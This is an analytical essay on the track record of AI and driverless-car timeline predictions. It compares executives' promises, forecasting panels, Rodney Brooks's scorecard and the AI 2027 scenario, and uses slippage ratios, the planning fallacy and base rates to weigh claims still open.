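The second target is bigger, and OpenAI's descriptions of it don't quite match. In the livestream, Pachocki spoke of a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and of a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman called it "a legitimate AI researcher". Heaven described a system of many agents, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center". The September post drops "fully" and describes the aim as an automated researcher that works under human supervision. A system that completes one large project under supervision might meet the September description but none of the others.

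Altman said in 2025 that he preferred this target to AGI because OpenAI could "define what that means". The September post defines the intern but not the researcher. A definition would be most useful if OpenAI published it long before March 2028 and settled the points that it left open for the intern:

- How long and how vague the projects are. Pachocki's distinction from April already supplies the two scales. OpenAI could require, for example, that the system finish three-month projects when given only an aim, such as making training cheaper.
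- How often the system must succeed without help, on projects chosen beforehand, with unclear outcomes counted as failures.
- What it is compared with. If human teams attempted some of the same projects with the same computing power, nobody could credit the AI with the effect of extra chips.
- How to count a deliberate delay. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, and Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. If OpenAI chooses not to build the researcher by March 2028, a grader should be able to tell that apart from an inability to build it.

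Gear Live proposes checking whether better models arrive faster than they used to, a simpler test that needs no access to OpenAI's records. This is closer to what matters, but release dates also depend on computing power and safety decisions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, which slowed progress for reasons unrelated to its agents' research ability.

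Outside measurements would help too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR report that put the best time horizons at up to 27 hours, tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. OpenAI doesn't control METR's grading, but OpenAI's strongest internal system may be well ahead of any public model. Task length is a larger problem. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 600 hours by March 2028, or between three and four months of full-time work. An evaluator using the same method would then have to pay skilled people to spend months on each task.

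## How sceptics, forecasting panels and scenario writers did over the same years

Professional forecasters, long-standing sceptics such as Rodney Brooks, and scenario writers made predictions about the same years, and they had less to gain from naming early dates than OpenAI and its rivals. Most of the forecasters and sceptics expected too little of AI. AI 2027, the scenario from which Ryan Greenblatt built his timetable, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

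### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025 the organisers could grade 38 of the questions.

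Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to four events that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
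| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the logarithmic score, the experts scored about 1.9 bits higher on the Olympiad question (log₂(8.6 ÷ 2.3)) and about 6 bits higher on all four questions combined. If the four outcomes were independent, that would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by about 65. But anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed all four for the same reason, so the evidence is weaker than that. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

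The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who make a career of a technology tend to believe in it.

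In both groups, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. Both groups did far better than the Forecasting Research Institute's sample of educated members of the public.

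The next batch of questions falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A later panel predicted AI's abilities much better, though it forecast only one year ahead. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. They were mostly junior and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results.

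| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
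| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The panel's largest proportional error was on public concern, which it put at about three times the true level. The error on revenue is more surprising, because even these enthusiasts guessed too low. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, and tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

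Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the tournament, too, participants who did well on the 38 questions held much the same views on long-term risk as those who did badly. A good record on one-year questions is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

### Software, sales and machinery

The tournament suggests that forecasters expect advances in software too late and physical deployment too early. A plausible reason is that AI reaches gold-medal level as soon as one model solves enough problems, while the price of hydrogen falls only after many companies have built plants and found buyers. Driverless cars also fit the pattern, but the pattern rests on only four questions about AI and two about climate technology, and other evidence fits it less well.

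Brooks admits that he missed a success in physical technology, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX had launched it 46 times in the eight years before he published his predictions in January 2018, and launched it more than 500 times in the next eight. Brooks had made no specific forecast about Falcon 9, but he says the growth surprised him. SpaceX already had a working rocket and was launching many of its own satellites, so it did not have to wait for customers.

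The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record on a wider range of subjects. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers grade them a year later. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. With half credit for the partly right ones, the score is 57%. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, the writers scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

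Some of those groups contain only four predictions, but they suggest that forecasts could also be divided by how many other people have to act. That number may matter more than whether the forecast is about something physical. One laboratory can produce a research result by itself, while a merger needs a buyer, a seller and usually several regulators. A robotaxi service needs permits as well as software. Revenue is a partial exception, because AI companies need millions of customers but each can sign up without waiting for the rest.

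Revenue can also be high while adoption is slow, since a few heavy users can spend a lot. In August 2026, Sam Altman said that AI would take longer to become mainstream than he and others had expected. He said that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize" (Wright, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*).

The 48% is the closest figure here to a base rate for specific one-year predictions by well-informed people, but it is imperfect because the writers choose events they consider unusual and then grade themselves. They do seem willing to mark themselves down. They predicted that opposition to data centres would become an issue in the 2026 American election campaigns and affect the results. It did become an issue, but State of AI Report records the prediction as only partly right. The 2025 edition had the fewest fully correct predictions so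 far, two out of ten, with five partly right and three wrong.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has kept the best-known record of sceptical predictions. In January 2018 he made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human space flight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, and others "by" a certain year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

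| Prediction | Brooks's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | Not before 2021 | Cruise charged for driverless rides from 2022, but Brooks doesn't count them |
| Such taxis in ten major cities, in cars that people also drive | Not before 2025 | Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
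| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Open |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Arguably in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of American car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025 |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
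| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory, in general use | 2025 | Not met, in Brooks's view |

Brooks has done well, but a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives early, so a sceptic who writes "no earlier than 2030" about something impossible will always be right. Brooks holds himself to a stricter standard on electric cars. They are so far from 30% of sales that he calls himself "way too optimistic", although his prediction, read literally, will almost certainly come true. The admission is modest, but it also supports his general argument that technology spreads more slowly than people think.

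The objection that Brooks reads his own criteria generously is partly right. He protects his date of 2032 by refusing to count Waymo's remotely assisted cars as driverless, but he is much less strict when he counts language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning. They are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers. A grader as strict as Brooks is about Waymo would leave this prediction open until the end of 2027. His strictness doesn't always help him, though. If he had accepted Cruise's taxis as driverless, they would have confirmed his first prediction, because they arrived after 2021.

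His forecast about language models is newer and less specific. In March 2025 he predicted that, over the ten years to 2036, models that could explain which data led to their answers would be key to tolerable products, and that companies would surround models with mechanisms to "keep them boxed in". In January 2026 he added that boxing models in made them better, while more training didn't necessarily do so.

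The events of 2026 support about half of this. AI's most impressive results came in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers can reject false proofs and tests can catch faulty code, which is roughly the kind of mechanism he meant. But there is little sign that tracing answers back to data was key to any of the progress. The models also improved greatly, which is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on the box. The prediction has nine years left, and its wording is vague enough that he may never have to call it wrong.

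### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a scenario called AI 2027. It describes month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes enough numbers for the group to measure how fast real events are progressing compared with its timeline.

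The group calls this the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of one third. Pace is 1 divided by the slippage ratio, so a pace of one third is a slippage ratio of 3.

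In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario had predicted, equivalent to a slippage ratio of 1.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with the predicted 85%.

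The 65% depends heavily on how the group combined its measures. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged within each category before combining the categories. That choice is sensible, since seven measures of the same thing shouldn't count seven times, but a plain average of the fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

One measure was also far below the rest: the "uplift" from AI, meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. This was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start of the scenario, as one of its members explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Measuring progress from a lower starting point made the scenario look further behind.

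By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The rise alone doesn't show that AI had sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The update also lists clear misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The group's biggest numerical error was overestimating public concern about AI, as the AI Digest panel had also done.

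The estimate of uplift changed again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed to calculate that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold acceleration. That put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario, although in February it had been the measure furthest behind. AI research may well have sped up sharply in between, but a swing this large also shows that the earlier estimates were poor. METR's own range for the overall speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

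### Why the scenario was set in 2027

When the scenario came out, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought that AGI would *probably* arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, or mode, but his median was 2028. The two differ when there is a long tail of later possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

- 10% before 2027
- 25% in 2027
- 18% in 2028
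- 10% in 2029
- 37% later, or never

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 35%. It passes 50% during 2028, so the median is 2028. Kokotajlo was in roughly this position. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

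Writing a scenario step by step also tends to make its timeline too short. If each step most often takes two months but sometimes takes a year, a writer who always picks the most likely length will end up with a shorter total than the real steps usually take.

Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which made the writers' change of mind look about a year larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians, some reconstructed from old remarks. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

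| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both medians fell steeply for years, rose during 2025, and fell again in 2026. By then the group mostly tracked a nearer milestone, an AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. In August he moved it to November 2027. In November the whole team predicted that during 2027 AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers as well, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

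Changing direction like this is not a fault, because a forecaster who could tell which way the next revision would go should already have made it. Good forecasts therefore move both earlier and later, whereas Musk's dates for self-driving have nearly always moved later. The size of the group's last revision is more worrying than the change of direction. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group now believed in. Either the group's ranges were too narrow or it is now relying too heavily on a single report by METR. Lifland and colleagues say they don't know exactly where the model went wrong.

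In his 2024 scenario *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the AGI claim as open and the revenue figure as well behind. In spring 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion to $20 billion. Aschenbrenner overestimated revenue, whereas the AI Digest panel underestimated it.

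### Sceptics who were wrong

Failed predictions by sceptics are harder to find than failed promises by executives, partly because sceptics seldom give dates. For example, the claim that language models will never understand anything has no deadline and usually no test. The superforecasters' 2.3% estimate is the best-documented failed prediction by sceptics because they had to give a number.

Brooks made two more predictions that proved too pessimistic. He allowed at least fourteen years for a free-choice taxi, which arguably arrived in seven. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that it was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla began giving paid rides in such cars that September, and by December it had registered more than 1,200 of them in Texas. What counts as "realistic" is debatable, but the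 rides began within nine months. If "years" means at least two, the slippage ratio is below 0.4, which is proportionally as large a miss as an executive's promise that takes two and a half times as long as promised.

The *State of AI Report* also made a sceptical prediction that proved wrong. It predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the robots did not yet have a market, but investors kept funding them. The report calls this its worst recent miss.

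Greenblatt, who gave powerful AI by early 2027 only a 6% chance, had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results could be checked easily and with few resources. The real figure seems to be about 20 times, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His adjustment for ordinary work inside AI companies held up better. He still finds that the tasks AI can complete there are a half to a third as long as in METR's tests.

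Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. That is a slippage ratio of between 1 and 3, which fits Amodei's prediction about code. Todd says he underestimated progress too. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, but the abilities he projected for the end of 2026 turned out too modest.

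Experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected the previous summer (*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026)). More people brought their dates forward after METR's November report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) collects these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* and notes that many sceptics remain unpersuaded.

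## What the cases share, and how much weight a new claim deserves

Forecasters who brought their dates forward in late 2026 were reacting to new measurements of AI. Someone who hears a chief executive name a year usually has no such measurements, but can look up how earlier claims turned out. The table compares sixteen earlier claims. For those still unmet, the time taken is counted up to 5 December 2026.

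| Claim | Time promised | Time taken | Slippage ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 39.5 years | 4 | Met late |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | 61 years so far | At least 3 | Unmet |
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience a driverless car | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 | Met late; dropped in silence |
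| Musk, 2015: a car drives itself on any road | 2 years | 11 years so far | At least 5.5 | Unmet; date moved, scope narrowed |
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume robotaxi | 5.4 years | 10.3 years so far | At least 1.9 | Unmet; date moved, openly conceded |
| Lyft, 2016: most rides are autonomous | 5 years | 10.2 years so far | At least 2 | Unmet; date moved, recast as an aspiration |
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 5 years | About 10 years, for abdominal scans | About 2 | Scope narrowed, openly conceded |
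| GM, 2017: a driverless service at scale | 25 months | 55 months, for about 30 cars | 2.2 | Delay openly conceded; small service late |
| Waymo, March 2018: a self-driving service for the public | 9 months | 30 months | 3.3 | Met late |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 20 months | 7.6 years so far | At least 4.5 | Unmet; date moved |
| Amodei, 2023: a model seems well educated for an hour | 2 to 3 years | 2 years | 0.7 to 1 | Arguably met on time |
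| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | 32 months so far | At least 1.5 | Unmet; date moved |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI does a mid-level engineer's work | 12 months | 16 months | 1.4 | Arguably met late |
| Musk, January 2025: unsupervised paid rides in Austin | 5 months | 12 months | 2.4 | Scope narrowed, then met late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 6 months | At most 18 months, at Anthropic | About 3 | Scope narrowed |
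| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern | 11 months | 10 months | 0.9 | Met on time, by OpenAI's own grading |

Some of these ratios make the prediction look more accurate than it was, because they measure the time until something smaller than the promised thing appeared. GM's ratio of 2.2, for example, is based on a few dozen cars that operated at night.

The most common response was to move the date, in five of the sixteen cases, followed by narrowing the scope in four and openly conceding in three. Only two claims came true on time, and both of those grades are uncertain because OpenAI judged its own prediction and Amodei's test was how a model would seem to one person in one conversation.

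### What separates the claims that came close

All six unmet claims predicted something universal or very large in scale: any work, any road, high volume, most rides, a million cars, an AI smarter than anyone. The ten that came true in some form either required only one machine, one service or one company's staff, or were made by a speaker who accepted that as enough. With sixteen cases this could be partly luck, but the size of a claim is the clearest warning sign in the table.

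A precise claim is different from one with a small scope. Precise wording makes a claim possible to grade, but it doesn't make the date more likely to be right. Musk's claim about Austin named the city, the month and the kind of service, and the unsupervised rides still took 2.4 times as long as promised. OpenAI's intern was on time, probably in part because OpenAI had barely described it.

Short deadlines didn't improve the ratios either. Five of the claims were due within a year, and their median ratio is 2.4. A short deadline does limit the delay, since none of those five was more than two years late, but only if the speaker doesn't name a short deadline every time. In May 2023 Musk expected full autonomy that year, and the ratio for that claim has already passed 5.

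Whether the forecaster controls the result matters more. On 22 January 2026 Musk said he expected approval for the supervised version of Full Self-Driving in Europe and China the following month. In December he was still hoping for approval in China and across the European Union by the end of the year, according to 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Customers elsewhere were already using the software, but only governments could grant the approval. A wait of about five weeks has become one of more than ten months, at least 8.5 times as long. Lyft and Hinton were also predicting what other people would do.

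But a company that controls its product can still miss its date, as Ford and Tesla both have with their own cars. Control also lets a company decide what to release on the promised day. Tesla could open its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 because it was free to put a human safety monitor in the passenger seat.

The five claims about AI since 2023 came closer to their dates than the eight about driverless cars, with a median ratio of 1.4 against at least 2.3. Part of the gap exists because the AI claims are recent, and a one-year promise from early 2025 cannot yet have a ratio of 5. Software in general is not especially likely to arrive on time. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average. Simon's chess champion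 needed no permits or roads, yet it took four times as long as he said. The recent AI claims probably did well because the models were improving very fast and their makers could use a new one on the day it was ready.

### Why the dates were too early

People with nothing to sell also finish later than they predict. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students nearing the end of their final-year theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a slippage ratio of 1.6. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their most accurate estimate. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and more than half missed that one too.

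The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In later experiments, Buehler and his colleagues had people think aloud while making predictions. They mostly described how the work ahead would unfold and seldom mentioned how long such work had taken them before. When they did recall earlier delays, they tended to blame outside causes that they didn't expect to recur. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

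People can know how long similar projects took and still ignore that record when planning their own. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% had never finished, that he could recall none that took less than seven years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum.

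This explains Ford and Tesla better than it explains Hinton, who wasn't planning any work of his own. Hinton and Simon made a different mistake by assuming that what had worked on one task would soon work on a much larger one. Neither had a product to promote, so selling can't be the only reason people predict dates that are too early.

Deliberate distortion is plainly part of the reason these predictions failed. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls it "strategic misrepresentation" and treats it as lying. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued for years about whether late projects come from honest optimism or from misrepresentation, and settled on both. Optimism dominates when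 little is at stake. As the money and the pressure grow, misrepresentation explains more of the error, but the optimism remains. Flyvbjerg also cites experiments in which a sense of power made people more optimistic about risks, which is relevant here because the forecasters are largely chief executives.

Ehsan calculates that in December 2026 Tesla's shares cost about 196 times the earnings analysts expected for 2027, a price that only makes sense if driverless cars arrive roughly when Musk says. Predicting an early date supports the share price today, and missing it hurts the company only later, if at all. It is also suggestive that Lyft was more cautious in its share prospectus than in Zimmer's essay.

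None of this shows that a particular speaker lied. Musk may believe every date he gives. A listener who only wants to know when the car will arrive can use past results to correct the predicted date, whether or not the speaker believes it.

### What people say after a miss

Experts often fail to learn from their missed predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied why in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected predictions from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked them beforehand how much they would change their minds if events went against them. When events did, they changed their minds less than they had said they would, and gave reasons for it. CXO Advisory summarises three as "off on timing, close call, bad luck", and the book lists others. Makers of self-driving cars and AI have given most of these reasons too.

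- *Just off on timing.* Hinton said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Musk's version is that he does deliver in the end.
- *Almost right.* Six months after his prediction about code, Amodei put Claude's share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%".
- *Something unforeseeable intervened.* Ford cited the pandemic when it moved its launch to 2022.
- *The conditions were never in place.* Musk said in April 2020 that regulatory approval was "the big unknown".
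- *An unlikely thing happened.* This is open only to people who gave odds, so hardly any executive can use it.

An excuse on this list may well be true, but it is useful to check whether it accounts for the whole miss. Simon was off on timing, but that is a weak defence of a claim that was mainly about a date. The pandemic did disrupt Ford, but Ford had dropped "high volume" a year earlier and still had no public driverless service in 2022. Tesla's software needed a supervisor throughout 2020, so there was no driverless product for regulators to delay.

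Tetlock also measured experts' overconfidence. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events experts are 90% sure of happen about 70% of the time.

### Stretching the date

The simplest correction is to multiply the promised time by a ratio from similar past claims. In Flyvbjerg's version, reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The method makes little use of the new project's details because they are what forecasters tend to be optimistic about. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004.

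Leaving out claims about unfinished projects makes the record look better than it is, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished. Four of the 37 students still hadn't completed their theses when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later, and the average of 55.5 days covers only the other 33. If two semesters are about 240 days, including those four at that length raises the average to 75 days. That figure is a minimum, because nobody knows whether or when the four finished.

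The sixteen claims in the table show the same effect. The ten that came true in some form have an average ratio of about 2.2. Including the six unmet ones at their lowest possible values raises the average to 2.5, and it rises slightly every day they remain unmet. The median is steadier. It would be 2.1 if all six came true tomorrow and just over 3 if none ever did. So a listener who knows nothing else about a famous claim could multiply the promised time by two or three. Famous claims aren't a fair sample, so that range is probably somewhat too harsh for ordinary ones.

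Stretching works badly on a repeated promise. Suppose a Tesla can drive itself anywhere at the end of 2028. Musk's claim of December 2015 would have a ratio of 6.5, his claim of May 2023 a ratio of about 9, and his claim of December 2026 a ratio of 1.9. The same delivery date would give three very different multipliers, and nobody could have known in advance which to apply to the latest date.

### What a repeated claim tells a listener

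For repeated claims it is better to ask how much the statement should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

A listener might think there is a 10% chance that something will happen next year, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a speaker says "next year" every year, they would make the claim whether or not it was true, so the listener should stay at 10%. Another speaker might say "next year" in 90% of the years when the thing is about to happen and in 10% of the other years. This speaker is nine times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, so the odds become 9 to 9 and the listener should move to 50%.

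A biased forecast can still be very informative. The students in Buehler's study were far too optimistic, but those who predicted later dates did finish later. The correlation was 0.77, so the predictions accounted for about 59% of the variance in the results. Multiplying each student's estimate by 1.6 would have given a decent forecast. Musk's dates for self-driving can't be corrected this way, because from 2018 to 2026 the wait he predicted stayed at about a year while the true wait was changing.

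His claims do show that Tesla is still trying, which was useful to know in the years when Ford and GM gave up. Tesla's head of AI was more specific than the company had usually been when he named the second quarter of 2027 for customers' cars, so that date deserves more attention than another "end of next year". An executive's announcement of a delay deserves even more, since companies seldom announce delays unless they have to.

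### Ten misses and a 99% claim

If the statement itself tells a listener nothing, what remains is the base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, which a reader of Greenblatt's forecast applied to METR's unbroken trend, also works for a run of failures. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the first attempt. Each failure then makes high rates less plausible without ruling out success.

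Musk first promised a car that would drive its owner anywhere for the end of 2017. Counting from that year through 2026, of which less than four weeks remain, customers have waited ten years without getting one. With no successes in ten attempts, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%, for 2027, while Musk says 99%. The 8% depends on the starting assumption. A common alternative, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, leads to 4.5%, and no reasonable choice comes near 99%. To move from 1 in 12 to 99%, a listener would need evidence about 1,100 times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

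Large projects in general do no better. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner found that 91.5% of them run over budget, over schedule or both, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business.

Laplace's rule treats each year as independent of the years before it. But work on a tunnel accumulates, and a tunnel that takes ten years to dig will count as a failure nine times and then open. An engineer who knows that the diggers have 200 metres left and cover 50 a month should use those figures instead of the rule. Trend data of this kind deserve priority when they measure the thing the claim is about and cover a longer period than the forecast does, and when no separate obstacle, such as a permit, stands in the way.

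The growth of Tesla's fleet in Texas doesn't meet those conditions. The number of registered robotaxis rose from 811 to 1,958 in 44 days, doubling about every 35 days. Nine more doublings would bring it to a million in October 2027. But a six-week trend would have to continue for ten more months, with the factory building enough cars and the cities supplying enough passengers. METR's measurements of time horizons go back years and have held up across many models, so they are a much better reason to set a base rate aside.

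### Claims that are still open

Five well-known claims have target dates between 2027 and 2031. The table shows longer timelines for four of them. The timeline for Tesla's claim uses ratios from the company's recent launches, and the other three use ratios from 1.4 (the median for recent claims about AI) to 3.

| Claim | Latest date it allows | Multiplier | Stretched date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: customers' cars drive unsupervised in its robotaxi zones | June 2027 | 1.9 to 2.4 | February to June 2028 |
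| Suleyman: most white-collar tasks fully automated | August 2027 | 1.4 to 3 | March 2028 to August 2030 |
| Musk: unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | December 2027 | None that is usable | None |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 1.4 to 3 | March 2029 to January 2033 |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | January 2031 | 1.4 to 3 | January 2033 to January 2041 |

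The 8% for Musk's 2027 claim assumes he means a car that its owner can use anywhere, and on that reading it is probably too high. Every country has its own rules on driverless cars, and as Ehsan notes, insurers and courts have yet to decide who pays when one crashes. If only twenty large countries had to agree, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, the chance that all would is about 1%. Governments copy one another, so the true chance is higher, but not high enough to make the claim likely. The odds are better if Musk means only that the software could cope with the roads.

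**Tesla's second quarter.** This claim is smaller, and Tesla controls most of what it needs. Since 2025, the company and Musk have met three short-range dates: opening in Austin with monitors, having a car drive itself from the factory to a customer, and starting Cybercab production. They missed five: reaching half the American population, eight to ten metropolitan areas, and an Austin fleet without monitors, all by the end of 2025; Chinese approval in February 2026; and seven new cities by June 2026. They are about to miss a sixth, for owners' cars to join the fleet during 2026. Adding one success and one failure to this record of three successes in nine attempts gives 4/11, or about 36%. If Tesla is late, the delay would probably last months, because similar cars already carry passengers in the same zones.

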